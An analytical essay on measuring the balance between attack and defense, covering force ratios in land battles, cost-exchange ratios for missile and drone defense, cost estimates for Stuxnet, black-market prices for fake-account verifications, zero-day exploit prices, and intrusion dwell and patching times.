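Stephen Biddle's 2004 book *Military Power* argues that force employment, meaning how armies use their forces, matters more than either numbers or technology. According to the Dupuy Institute's summary, Biddle sorts existing explanations of victory into those based on numerical superiority, better technology, and force employment, which covers tactics, doctrine, skill, morale and leadership. He finds all three plausible but none empirically proven, and concedes that predictions based on force employment have a poor record.

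Armies attacking at similar force ratios can get very different results, as they did around Kharkov and Kursk in 1943. German units attacking with 1.18 to 1.87 times the defenders' numbers failed in 1 of 17 engagements, while Soviet units attacking at similar ratios failed in about half of 11. The Dupuy Institute infers that German divisions were two or three times as good as Soviet ones, a difference about as large as the advantage the three-to-one rule gives defenders. In the Arab-Israeli wars, the institute found that outnumbered attackers won 13 of 17 engagements, which it attributes to the Israelis' superior combat capability.

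These comparisons support Biddle's claim that numbers alone explain little, but they don't isolate the effect of force employment, since the armies also differed in equipment and other ways. The effect is clearer in Davis's model, where a commander can halve the overall ratio he needs by concentrating his troops, with no change in soldiers or weapons. A defender can undo much of that advantage by breaking off a battle and moving troops to where they are needed. Davis thinks this ability can be worth more than prepared defenses.

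Technology and force employment also affect each other. In the 1991 Gulf War, American generals knew that the Iraqis had not detected their troops massing for the attack, and American air power would have made it hard for the Iraqis to respond anyway. Davis concludes that even a much smaller coalition army could have broken through. Surveillance and aircraft helped make it safe to concentrate the troops, which an assessor who credited the result to better tanks would miss.

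Dupuy multiplied each side's strength by factors for terrain, surprise, defensive posture and the relative effectiveness of the troops, and called the result combat power. According to the Dupuy Institute, once an analyst has quantified all the circumstances, the side with more combat power always won. We should be suspicious of that perfect record, since an army's victories can't confirm its effectiveness rating if the analyst based the rating on them. To test the method, an analyst would need to derive the factors from earlier battles and use them to predict who won later ones.

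### Battles that commanders chose to fight

Even perfect records of every battle would give a biased picture, because commanders attack where they expect to win. Dupuy made this point in a passage the Dupuy Institute reproduces. A battle usually happens only if both sides think they have a chance, since otherwise the attacker stays put or the defender withdraws. Dupuy estimated that surprise multiplies a force's strength by 1.5 to 2.5, so a commander who expects to achieve it will attack with less than a three-to-one advantage. A commander who believes his troops are better will do the same.

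The recorded attacks at low ratios are therefore unusually promising ones. Suppose commanders have 100 opportunities to attack at 1.5 to 1. In 30 of them they can achieve surprise and would win 80 percent of the time. In the other 70 they can't, and would win only 20 percent of the time. If they attack only when they can achieve surprise, the recorded success rate is 80 percent. If they attacked every time, it would be 38 percent.

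High ratios can be misleading in the opposite direction. A commander may gather five times the defender's numbers precisely because the position is strong, which would help explain why attackers in the table did no better at five to one than at two and a half. Historians add a further filter when they decide what to write down. Hickman, in *Engagement-level preponderance and casualties*, warns that a focus on major battles obscures the many lesser engagements. (Records of other kinds of attack have similar problems.)

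Selection can completely hide the effect of a defensive technology. Suppose the defenders in the example acquire a surveillance system that makes surprise impossible in 20 of the 30 promising cases. Commanders now launch 10 attacks instead of 30 and still win 80 percent of them. Someone who looked only at the success rate would conclude that the system had achieved nothing, although successful attacks had fallen from 24 to 8.

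## Calculating what an attacker must spend to overcome a defense

When the two sides field different kinds of weapons, such as drones against missiles, force ratios don't help much, so assessors compare costs instead. The marginal cost-exchange ratio is what the attacker pays for one more unit of attack, divided by what the defender pays to offset it. If a $300 attack takes $100 to offset, the ratio is 3. A ratio below 1 means the attacker can keep adding to the attack for less than the defender pays to offset it.

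### Working out the ratio

The assessor first chooses a unit of defense, such as one drone shot down or one warehouse protected. The assessor then finds the cheapest way past that defense that still gets the attacker what he wants, and calculates the ratio between the cost of the defense and the cost of the attack.

The hard part of this calculation is finding the attacker's cheapest way past the defense. Suppose a burglar would need $5,000 in tools and time to defeat a $1,000 lock. The ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's is 5 only if he has to go through the door. If he can break a window for $50, the ratio is 0.05, and a better lock won't raise it.

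The marginal ratio can also differ greatly from the average one. Suppose a company has spent $10 million on guards and cameras, and burglars have spent $1 million trying to get past them. The average ratio is only 0.1. But if one more $500 camera would force the burglars to spend another $2,000, the marginal ratio is 4 and the camera looks worth buying. The marginal ratio can also change as spending grows. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Garfinkel and Dafoe find that extra investment tends to help attackers when both sides invest little, and defenders when both invest a lot.

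Defenses sometimes fail, so the price of a shot is less than the price of an interception:

cost per interception = cost per shot / probability of a hit

A $100,000 missile that hits half the time costs $200,000 per interception if the defender fires one missile at a time and stops after a hit. If there is no time for that and the defender fires two at once, he pays $200,000 for a 75 percent chance of success, or about $267,000 per interception.

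### Nitze's test for missile defense

In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, argued against a full defense of American cities partly because the Soviet Union could cancel it out by building more missiles. In February 1985 Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, turned this reasoning into a formal test for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's program to stop Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. The defense had to be able to survive an attack on itself and be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that adding defense had to be cheaper than adding enough offense to overcome it. Otherwise the defense would encourage the Soviet Union to build more missiles.

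The test was hard for a defense to pass. Suppose the United States could destroy one more warhead for every $60 million it spent. If a Soviet missile with ten warheads cost $200 million, each extra warhead would cost $20 million, and the ratio of Soviet to American costs would be one-third. If the Soviet Union could instead add a $1 million decoy that the defense couldn't tell from a warhead, the ratio would fall to one-sixtieth.

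At any moment, most interceptors in orbit are too far from a given launch site to stop a missile fired from it. If one in ten is within reach, the defender has to put ten more in orbit to offset each missile the attacker adds to a salvo from that site. Calculating the ratio from the price of a single interceptor would make it look ten times better for the defender than it is.

### Drones and interceptors

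The same calculation now applies to drones. The prices in this example are round figures close to those widely reported from the war in Ukraine in 2025, and the hit rates are invented. The attacker sends a long-range Shahed-type drone, which costs about $35,000.

| Interceptor | Cost per shot | Chance of a hit | Cost per interception | Marginal cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | 80% | $5 million | 0.007 |
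| Small interceptor drone | $3,000 | 30% | $10,000 | 3.5 |

A defender who uses Patriots pays more than $140 for each dollar the attacker spends. With interceptor drones, the attacker pays $3.50 for each dollar the defender spends, even though the drones miss more than twice as often as they hit. The attacker would still spend more than the defender unless the drones' chance of a hit fell below about 9 percent.

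The attacker has cheaper options than sending another Shahed. If he sends a $5,000 unarmed decoy that the defender can't tell from a Shahed, the ratio falls from 3.5 to 0.5. The decoy also uses up interceptors that the defender needs for the armed drones behind it. Another option is an exploding drone of the kind used in Ukraine, which *Outer Space Cyberattacks* (2024) prices at a few hundred dollars. These drones belong in the calculation for a trench near the front, but not for a power station 500 kilometers away, which they can't reach.

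The $10,000 also leaves out radars and crews. If those cost $20 million a year and the defender shoots down 1,000 drones that year, the average cost per interception is $30,000 and the average ratio is only about 1.2. The marginal ratio is still 3.5 as long as the existing crews can handle one more drone. Once they can't, the defender has to pay for another crew, and the marginal ratio falls sharply until that crew has enough drones to handle.

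### Why a bad ratio need not mean a bad defense

Firing a $4 million missile at a $35,000 drone can easily be the right decision, because the defender should compare the cost of the missile with the damage it prevents. If the drone is certain to hit its target unless intercepted, a missile that works 80 percent of the time is worth firing when the drone would do more than $5 million of damage. If the drone has only a 50 percent chance of hitting, the threshold is $10 million. Protecting a large electrical substation or a crowded apartment building would justify the shot in either case.

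(This takes $4 million as the true cost of using the missile. If the defender has only a few left, and will need them next week against ballistic missiles that nothing else can stop, the true cost is higher.)

Whether a defender can keep up also depends on its budget. At a ratio of 0.5, a defender must spend $200 million to offset $100 million of drones, which a rich country can afford for years. At a ratio of 2, a defender needs only $500 million to offset $1 billion of drones, but one with a budget of $50 million still can't afford it.

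So the ratio is most useful for judging a long contest in which both sides can keep adding forces, as the United States and the Soviet Union could. A missile defense that failed Nitze's test against the Soviet Union might still be worth having against a country that can afford only a dozen missiles.

### The cost of breaking into a computer

In 2000 Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood proposed measuring the strength of a computer system by its adversary work factor, the effort an attacker must make to reach a stated goal, and tried the idea in laboratory experiments. An assessor can do something similar by hiring a red team, a group of friendly attackers, and timing them with and without a new defense. Suppose the team needs 40 hours to reach the payroll records without the defense and 100 hours with it. At $150 an hour, the defense has added $9,000 to the cost of the attack. If the defense costs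 $3,000 to install, the ratio of added attack cost to defense cost is 3.

Stuart Schechter's related measure, cost-to-break, is the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a flaw in the system. A red team that gets in for $15,000 has shown that the cost-to-break is at most $15,000. It can't show that no one else would do it for less. (Finding a lower limit is one use of the market prices for exploits.)

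Good data on attackers' effort is hard to collect. Brandon Valeriano, a political scientist, suggests in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* (2017) that war games could supply estimates of how often cyber operations succeed. Rebecca Slayton disagrees in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017). In 2015 she asked an organizer of the National Security Agency's annual defense exercise how many attempts a successful intrusion took. The organizers hadn't recorded this because doing so would have distracted the attackers, and they thought the exercise was too artificial to be a good source of data. Real intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts and dead ends, which are also part of the effort. These are good reasons to distrust existing exercises, but they don't rule out designing one for measurement.

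Attackers can also reuse software, whereas a drone that explodes can be used only once. If an intrusion program costs $100,000 to write and works on 1,000 companies, the average cost is $100 per company, and the marginal cost of attacking the last one may be close to zero. Each company still has to pay for its own defense. The cost of a red team's attack built from scratch will therefore overstate what attackers spend on most victims. AI may create a similar asymmetry, since *Tipping the Scales* warns that defenders might be unable to afford to run the best models over all their systems, while attackers need to search only a part.

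Some claims about marginal costs rest on evidence about total spending. Huntley and Shives's *The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace* cites Martin Libicki's 2009 argument that offsetting another dollar of attack takes far more than another dollar of defense. Libicki's evidence was how much the US government spent on securing military networks, but a large budget may only mean that the government has a lot to protect. The paper gives a better reason to expect defense to cost more than attack. Even if both sides pay the same to find a flaw, patching every vulnerable network probably costs more than exploiting one.

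### Two estimates for Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, has attracted more cost estimates than most cyberattacks. Malone (2012), in *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, a thesis by a US Army major, estimates that the defender spent $7.30 for each dollar the attackers spent. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, finds that the attack very likely cost the attackers much more than the defense cost Iran. (Malone divides the defender's cost by the attacker's. Turned the other way up, his ratio is 0.14.)

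Malone and Slayton roughly agree about the defender's costs, which Malone puts at $34.3 million and Slayton at tens of millions of dollars. They disagree about the attackers, who spent $4.7 million according to Malone and hundreds of millions according to Slayton.

Malone's $4.7 million covers ten people for four years at an average government salary of about $88,000, their computing, one centrifuge at $20,000, and an extra 25 percent for secrecy. It includes no separate sum for spying, although he describes extensive reconnaissance and tests on working centrifuges. Slayton thinks intelligence was the main expense. Her International Security policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, explains that the attackers needed to know the detailed methods and settings that controlled pressure in the centrifuges. People don't generally keep such knowledge on computers, so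 getting it takes human spies. She also includes skilled labor on both sides, such as hackers, system administrators and nuclear engineers.

Malone also left out the four previously unknown software flaws that Stuxnet used. Bellovin suggests in *The Economics of Cyberwar* that such flaws might sell for $100,000 each. At that price, the four would add less than a tenth to Malone's total, so they explain little of the gap. Slayton's figure for the attackers seems much more plausible, because it is hard to believe that two governments spied on a secret nuclear plant, rehearsed on real centrifuges and wrote the worm for less than $5 million.

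The agreement about the defender's spending is not very reassuring, because the figure depends on what counts as defense. Malone had no figures for security at Natanz, so he averaged three estimates of Iran's whole nuclear budget, which ranged from $224 million to $826 million. He then assumed that Iran spent 7.8 percent of that average on security, as the US nuclear weapons agency did. His estimate therefore covers a year of security for the entire Iranian program, including fences and guards. Malone reasonably included physical security because Natanz was not connected to the internet, but the US agency spent only about 0.26 percent of its budget on information security. Using that percentage lowers Iran's cost to about $1.1 million and reverses Malone's result, since the attackers then outspent the defender by about four to one even if they spent only $4.7 million.

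Neither estimate is a marginal cost-exchange ratio, which would compare the least the attackers could have paid to get past the defenses with what Iran would have had to pay to stop them. The attackers probably paid far more than the minimum. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an estimate that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack, because the attackers wanted the damage to look like the result of unreliable equipment. Saboteurs who didn't mind discovery could have saved much of that money.

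Valeriano objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier, an enormous operation against the rather cheap security of an isolated plant. Slayton replies that influential cases are worth studying even if they aren't typical. She is right, but Valeriano's objection still limits what anyone can infer from Stuxnet about ordinary cybercrime. Slayton claims only order-of-magnitude accuracy for her estimates.

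The ratio may not have mattered much to either side. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year. She considers Stuxnet relatively ineffective because it delayed the program by less than three months. But if a delay is worth a proportionate share of the annual value, even two months would be worth over $1.6 billion, several times her estimate of the attack's cost.

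### How $1.32 became $131

Malone also estimated the balance between attack and defense for cyberspace as a whole. He priced the equipment, software and staff of low-cost and high-cost attackers and defenders, then compared the costs.

| Attacker | Defender | Defender's dollars per attacker's dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, $27,070 | Cheap, $35,625 | 1.32 |
| Expensive, $519,008 | Expensive, $1,358,926 | 2.62 |
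| Average, $273,039 | Average, $697,275 | 2.55 |
| Cheap, $27,070 | Expensive, $1,358,926 | 50.20 |

The summary of the thesis gives $1.32 as the general result, but it applies only when the attacker and defender are both cheap. Malone doesn't list the pairing of an expensive attacker with a cheap defender, which would come to 7 cents. Wages make up about 98 percent of the attacker's cost in both cases, so the result depends heavily on his assumption that criminals earn ordinary technology salaries.

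More seriously, the calculation doesn't connect spending to success. Malone says that an attack's cost depends mainly on the target's defenses, but he prices the two sides separately. His $27,070 attacker may be unable to get past the $35,625 defense, or may be able to do it for much less. The 1.32 is a ratio of two budgets, and would be a cost-exchange ratio only if someone showed that the attacker's budget was the minimum needed to beat that defense.

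To get the aggregate figure, Malone multiplied the costs by the number of attackers and defenders. He counted 5.7 million US companies and estimated that there were about 85,600 attackers, or one for every 67 companies. Multiplying the cheap ratio of 1.32 by 67 gives 88, and multiplying the expensive ratio of 2.62 by 67 gives 175. Malone's figure of about 131 is the average of the two. It is higher than the original ratios only because it counts 67 companies' defenses against each attacker, with prices unchanged. Dividing his total for all defenders by his total for all attackers gives 161 instead.

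The number of attackers is doubtful. Malone started from a report by Symantec, a security company, of 82 targeted attacks on companies per day. He multiplied this by 5.7 million, as if every company faced 82 attacks a day, and then worked out how many people it would take to scan that many addresses. If 82 was the total for all companies, as his description suggests, one person with his scanning software could scan that many addresses in about eleven minutes. Malone's total for defense is about $1.8 trillion a year, which he admits seems high. He cites a forecast that security spending might reach $86 billion in 2016.

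His largest ratio comes from the 2007 attacks on Estonia, which flooded government, bank and news websites with traffic. Malone compared $72,000 for renting hijacked computers with $30.5 million that the government, two banks and three news organizations might have spent on security in a year, for a ratio of 424. The attacks lasted about a month, and most of that security spending would have happened without them. (Readers should check such figures at the source. Huntley and Shives, in *Strategic Impacts of the Cyber Offense/Defense Balance*, give the Estonian ratio as 4.3.)

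An aggregate ratio can even get worse when defenders are gaining the advantage. Suppose a new technology makes attacks so unrewarding that nine-tenths of Malone's attackers give up, while companies keep spending what they spend now. Attack spending falls by nine-tenths, so defenders spend more than $1,300 for every dollar attackers spend, up from $131.

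## Inferring defense strength from black-market prices

Malone estimated what attackers spend by adding up their wages and equipment. For some attacks an assessor can look up a price instead, because companies sell the finished product online. The best-documented market is for fake accounts. Most large platforms text a code to each new user's phone, because someone who wants thousands of accounts should struggle to get that many phone numbers. Sellers get around this check with banks of SIM cards and often charge only a few cents per code.

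### From price to cost

Suppose it costs a seller 10 cents in SIM cards, equipment and labor to get one account past a platform's checks. If he charges 30 cents, a rival can charge 25 and take his customers, and competition can push the price down to just above 10 cents. If the platform then improves its checks so that each account costs 20 cents to produce, nobody can stay in business at 11 cents, and the price rises to just above 20. Someone who knew nothing about the platform's defenses could tell from the price that they had become about twice as expensive to beat.

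This works only if sellers compete, since a monopolist could keep charging 30 cents throughout. Sellers must also deliver the same quality as before, and buyers must have no cheaper alternative. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that people mostly use disposable phone numbers to get around these checks, and that messages for creating fake accounts had grown from thousands a year in 2018 to millions. If a platform accepts a public number that anyone can use for free, its check costs almost nothing to pass, whatever the paid sellers charge.

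Shared costs are another problem. Anton Dek, who helps run a price index at the University of Cambridge, says one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, and that sellers recover its cost from popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, so whatever they then sell for smaller platforms is profit. The price for a small dating app may therefore be low only because sales for Facebook have already covered the cost of the SIM card.

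Even in a competitive market, the price of a code covers only the sign-up check, and the platform may still block the account later. WhatsApp told Reuters that it also screens users by technical and behavioral signals (*Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers*, 2025). The price is best read as an upper limit on the cost of passing one check. If anyone can buy a working code for 10 cents, no attacker needs to pay more, but a government with its own SIM cards might pay less.

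### The Cambridge index

Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. It tracks the daily price of text-message verifications for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The data come from four sellers, which Reuters names as SMSActivate, 5Sim, SMShub and SMSPVA. (SMSPVA disputes that it belongs to a gray market, and says its customers include software testers and people who want privacy.)

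The study ran from July 25, 2024, to July 27, 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for five countries, and blue News' *What does a bot army cost?* (2025) adds prices for Turkey and Malta.

| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| Turkey | $2.54 |
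| Malta | $2.18 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

A Japanese phone number costs about 60 times as much as a Russian one. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Many of the same platforms operate in both Japan and Russia, so comparing prices between countries mostly measures how hard it is to get a phone number in each one, rather than how well platforms defend themselves.

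It is better to compare platforms within a single country. According to Reuters, a US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X. Jon Roozenbeek, a co-author of the study, thought stricter vetting might explain the higher prices for messaging apps, and called X "quite lax" by comparison. That is plausible, but greater demand for WhatsApp accounts may also raise the price.

The index's averaging method can also produce misleading results. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the index weights each price by the number of verifications on offer. Suppose sellers list 1,000 virtual numbers at 10 cents and 100 physical SIM cards at $1, for an average of 18 cents. If the platform starts rejecting the virtual numbers and sellers withdraw them, the average jumps to $1 although no seller has changed a price. If sellers keep the useless numbers listed, the average stays at 18 cents although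 the cheapest working number now costs $1.

The index's prices also depend on which sellers it includes. It favors those whose prices and stock are free to download, and it left out the second-largest seller partly because that seller was more expensive. This is sensible for finding the cheapest way past a check, but less so for estimating what a typical buyer pays. According to COTSI, several of the ten largest sellers are also suspected of reselling numbers, so there may be less competition than the number of websites suggests.

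### Paying for codes that don't work

The Cambridge researchers bought verifications and tried to use them. With one large seller, they could verify a fake US Facebook account 21 percent of the time, and with another, more than 90 percent. Most of the difference came from the type of number. Virtual numbers usually carry data showing that they belong to a business messaging service, and many platforms have learned to block them. A number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary phone company looks much more like a real customer's.

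As with missiles that miss, dividing the price by the success rate gives the cost of each success. The university reports success rates but not what each seller charged, so the prices here are invented. Suppose the unreliable seller charges 10 cents and the reliable one 30 cents. At success rates of 21 and 90 percent, a working verification costs 48 cents from the first and 33 cents from the second, so the seller with the higher price is the cheaper source. The unreliable seller would have to charge less than 7 cents to be cheaper.

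Failed attempts have other costs. Dek notes that some platforms ban the internet address behind a failed registration, so the buyer has to find another. If each attempt uses up 5 cents' worth of addresses and labor, the costs rise to 71 cents and 39 cents. If both sellers also refund codes that don't work, each failure costs the buyer only the 5 cents, and the totals are 34 cents and 36 cents. An assessor therefore needs to know the refund policy as well as the success rate.

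### The price of one more check

Prices from the same market can also show how much a particular check adds to the price of an account. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers, with Twitter's permission. The accounts cost between 1 and 20 cents each, with a median of 4 cents. Those with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, $17 more than those without one. Email addresses sold for only $5 or $6 per thousand. The rest of the difference may partly reflect the work of answering confirmation emails and differences between sellers.

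Phone checks had very different effects at different companies. In an October 2012 mailing-list exchange, Mike Hearn of Google suggested comparing the prices of Gmail and Hotmail accounts to see what Google's security had achieved. Kammerer (2012), in *registration for youtube, gmail over Tor*, answered that Gmail accounts cost $100 per thousand with phone verification and $95 without it. Hearn's comparison takes in everything that differs between two companies, including how much buyers want each kind of account. Kammerer's comes closer to isolating the phone check, which seems to have added half a cent per account. At Facebook, by contrast, Thomas and colleagues found accounts advertised at 10 cents without phone verification and 45 cents to $1.50 with it. (They had permission to buy only Twitter accounts, so some of the Facebook offers may have been scams.)

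### What happened when Twitter and Google responded

In 2013 Twitter disabled an estimated 95 percent of the accounts that the 27 sellers had registered, including their unsold stock. The researchers immediately ordered 14,067 more. Prices hadn't risen appreciably, but Twitter had already suspended 90 percent of these accounts when they were delivered. Two weeks later, the researchers bought another 6,879, of which 54 percent were already suspended on delivery.

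At the median price of 4 cents per account, a working account cost about 40 cents right after the purge and about 9 cents two weeks later. An observer who looked only at list prices would have concluded that the purge had failed, while one who measured quality only on the first day would have concluded that Twitter had permanently raised attackers' costs tenfold. Sellers' statements also pointed to a shortage of accounts. One told the researchers that every seller had lost its stock, and another website announced that it had temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts.

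In *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues bought phone-verified Google accounts for $85 to $500 per thousand and found that Google disabled 68 percent of them within a month. Prices at the cheaper end of the market fell by 30 to 40 percent during the study. If $85 was the lowest point, those accounts had cost around $120 to $140 before the drop.

Sellers had found a way to get phone numbers almost free. By solving one CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, they could get a new number from a free texting service. They used it to claim five forwarding numbers from Google Voice, Google's phone service, and then registered five accounts with each forwarding number. A human solver would do the puzzle for less than a tenth of a cent, and it yielded 25 accounts.

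In January Google blocked the phone numbers that sellers got by solving CAPTCHAs and limited other known internet-phone numbers to one account each. Account prices returned to their earlier level. When the researchers bought more accounts in April, only 12 percent used the most heavily abused carrier, compared with 80 percent before.

The team's conference paper, *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), describes the price fall only as correlated with the cheap phone numbers. But the case for a causal link is fairly strong. A change in demand wouldn't explain why sellers switched carriers, and prices stayed stable for accounts above $150 per thousand but fell for cheaper ones.

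The low prices could also have warned an assessor about the mistaken assumption that sellers bought a separate code for each account. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) uses prices from the Google study to work out what an account should have cost on that assumption. A code cost 14 cents, and the CAPTCHA and email address brought the total to 14.6 cents. Yet the cheapest accounts sold for 8.5 cents, which would not have covered the code alone.

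If sellers instead bought a SIM card for 14 to 42 cents and used it for five accounts, each account would have cost 3.4 to 9 cents. An assessor who assumed one phone number per account would have overstated the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. Maleki and colleagues caution that the prices don't prove that sellers shared SIM cards, since free internet phone numbers would also explain them.

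Their calculation also suggests a cheap defense, which is to allow only three accounts per phone number. With SIM cards at 42 cents, sharing would then save nothing, and an attacker's cost for 60 accounts would rise from $5.38 to $8.74. Someone who wants a single account would pay no more than before. The limit would burden legitimate users with several accounts on one number, which the model leaves out.

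### When demand moves the price

The University of Cambridge researchers also looked at prices in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Verification prices rose by an average of 12 percent for Telegram and 15 percent for WhatsApp. According to blue News, prices for the other six platforms they studied remained stable.

The researchers think people running influence campaigns were buying more accounts. WhatsApp and Telegram show an account's phone number to other users, so someone posing as a local voter needs a local number. On Facebook, most readers wouldn't notice that an account posting about a US election was registered in Russia, so buyers can use numbers from any country.

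Extra demand can push the price above sellers' costs until supply catches up. A seller who has 5,000 SIM cards from a small country, for example, can't get another 5,000 overnight. In a perfectly competitive market with unlimited supplies, the price wouldn't stay high for long, because sellers would produce more. A platform that attributed the 15 percent increase to its defenses would be mistaking higher demand from attackers for stronger defenses.

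WhatsApp and Telegram prices could have risen before elections because the platforms tightened their checks. Higher demand seems more likely, because Facebook and Instagram would have had similar reasons to tighten theirs, and their prices didn't rise. But an assessor can't tell from the price alone which explanation is right. The table shows what an assessor should expect to see under three explanations for a rise in the price of a WhatsApp verification in one country, assuming that WhatsApp applies any new check worldwide.

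| | WhatsApp tightens its checks | SIM cards get scarcer in that country | Demand rises in that country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifications sold | Fall | Fall | Rise |
| Success rate of test purchases | Falls, at least at first | Little change | Little change |
| Sellers | Some drop WhatsApp | Some drop the country | New ones may join |
| WhatsApp prices in other countries | Rise | Little change | Little change |
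| Other platforms' prices in that country | Little change | Rise | Little change, unless buyers want those accounts too |

The index publishes sellers' stock but not their sales. Stock can fall because customers are buying more or because sellers can't replenish it, so a higher price and lower stock don't show whether demand rose or defenses improved. Regular test purchases are more useful, because a new check usually makes codes fail, and there is no obvious reason a surge of buyers would.

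### SIM-farm bans and seizures

An assessor could apply the test to laws against SIM farms, installations that hold thousands of SIM cards at once. The University of Cambridge says that the UK passed such a law in April 2025 and that the index could track its effects once it was implemented. Blue News describes the ban as already in force that April. To compare prices before and after the ban, an assessor would first have to establish when it took effect.

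If the ban works by making British phone numbers scarcer, their price should rise on most platforms at once, while prices for numbers from neighboring countries stay about the same. If sellers can run British SIM cards from abroad, prices may not change.

Russia shows why an assessor should record missing prices too. After it banned third-party account registrations, sellers suspended verifications with Russian numbers as of September 2025. The 8 cents in the table above comes from before then. When a seller stops offering a product, its price doesn't rise in the data; it just disappears. Averaging whatever numbers remain could then make a successful ban look like no change at all. (Sellers operating from Russia continued to offer other countries' numbers, so buyers who didn't need a Russian one could switch.)

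Police seizures are useful because they have a definite date. In October 2025 Europol announced that police had seized about 1,200 SIM devices holding some 40,000 active SIM cards, in an operation centered on Latvia. This was after the *Science* paper's study year, but the index's daily records make it possible to compare prices before and after the seizure. The useful test would be whether prices rose for the countries whose SIM cards the police took, how long the rise lasted, and whether codes from the remaining sellers still worked.

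### Prices for zero-day exploits

A zero-day exploit is a program that breaks into a system through a software flaw before the software's maker has a patch for it. Governments pay large sums for these exploits. Rising prices may mean that software has become harder to break, but they could also mean that buyers have more money.

The exploit market is much further from perfect competition than the market for fake accounts. It has few buyers, most sales are secret, and a seller may be the only person who knows about a particular flaw. Many published prices are the most a buyer says it will pay, which may differ from what any seller has received. Zerodium, a company that bought exploits and supplied them to governments, offered up to $1 million for an iPhone exploit in 2015 and up to $2 million at the start of 2019. Those two offers can't show how much of the increase, if any, came from better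 security at Apple.

Comparing products helps show whether price changes reflect more than buyers' budgets. In September 2019 Zerodium raised its top offer for Android exploits to $2.5 million, above its top offer for the iPhone, and cut its offer for one less powerful type of iPhone exploit from $1.5 million to $1 million. Bigger budgets alone can't explain both changes. Zerodium's founder said that iPhone exploits were flooding the market and that Android was becoming harder to break. This is the kind of evidence on quantity that the test requires, but it came from a buyer with an interest in talking prices down. Counts of zero-days in use are another clue, but they include only the ones that defenders catch.

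Public offers can also set a lower limit on Schechter's cost-to-break, which a red team can't do. If a software company offers $200,000 for a working exploit and nobody claims it for a year, finding one probably costs more than that. The inference is weaker if hackers can sell to someone else for $1 million, or if few of them have heard of the offer. If many people claim the money, finding an exploit probably costs less than $200,000.

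An exploit's price can fall because defenses have improved. Suppose an intelligence agency will pay $1 million for each year that an exploit works. If the flaw usually stays secret for two years, the exploit is worth $2 million. If the software's maker starts finding and fixing such flaws within six months, the exploit is worth only $500,000, although the software is no easier to break. If developing the exploit costs $800,000, nobody will make one to sell at that price, so assessors will have no price to observe.

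## Timing detection and patching in computer intrusions

An exploit loses value when defenders fix the flaw sooner, so speed can help defenders even if their software is no harder to break. Security companies publish figures for three intervals. Dwell time is how long an intruder is in a network before being detected. Time to exploit is the time from a patch's release to the first known attack using the flaw, and is negative if the attack came first. The patch window is how long a flaw stays exploitable on a given system because nobody has applied the patch.

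| Day | Event | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| −7 | A spy agency uses the flaw against someone else | |
| 0 | The software's maker releases a patch | Time to exploit: −7 days |
| 12 | A ransomware group enters the hospital's server through the flaw | |
| 20 | The hospital installs the patch | Patch window: 20 days |
| 26 | The hospital notices the intruders | Dwell time: 14 days |

Installing the patch doesn't remove the ransomware group already inside the hospital's network. The patch window also leaves out the week before day 0, when attackers knew about the flaw and the hospital had no patch to install. *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), by Qualys, a company that sells patching software, adds the time attackers have an exploit before disclosure to the time organizations take to patch. For one flaw in WinRAR, a file-compression program, attackers had an exploit 110 days before disclosure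 and the average organization took another 137 days to fix the flaw, for a total of 247 days of exposure.

### Faster than before, or faster than the attacker

A defender gains only if its time falls relative to the attacker's. Suppose the ransomware group needs ten days inside the network to find and lock the patient records. Cutting the hospital's dwell time from 14 days to 11 won't save the records, but cutting it to 8 will. If the group then cuts its own time to five days, the hospital loses the records again, even though its dwell time has nearly halved.

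A hospital can patch faster and still be exposed for longer if attackers speed up by more. Suppose criminals start using a flaw ten days after the patch comes out, and the hospital installs the patch on day 20. It is exposed for ten days. The next year, it patches another flaw on day 15, but criminals start using that one on day 3. The hospital is now exposed for twelve days, two more than before, although it patched five days sooner.

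Attackers have sped up some steps. Criminals often divide the work, with one group breaking in and another carrying out the ransomware attack. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, found that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off to the second group fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. Security teams used to have about a working day to deal with a minor infection before a more dangerous group could use it, and now they have almost no time.

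But the damage may come long after those 22 seconds, because the second group may wait days before logging in. To find out whether defenders are worse off, an assessor would need to compare dwell time with the time from entry to locked files or stolen data.

### Dwell time from 2011 to 2025

Median dwell time in Mandiant's data was more than 400 days in 2011, according to Healey and Jain. It had fallen to 11 days by 2024, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts it at 14 days for 2025. For espionage cases alone, the 2025 median was 122 days.

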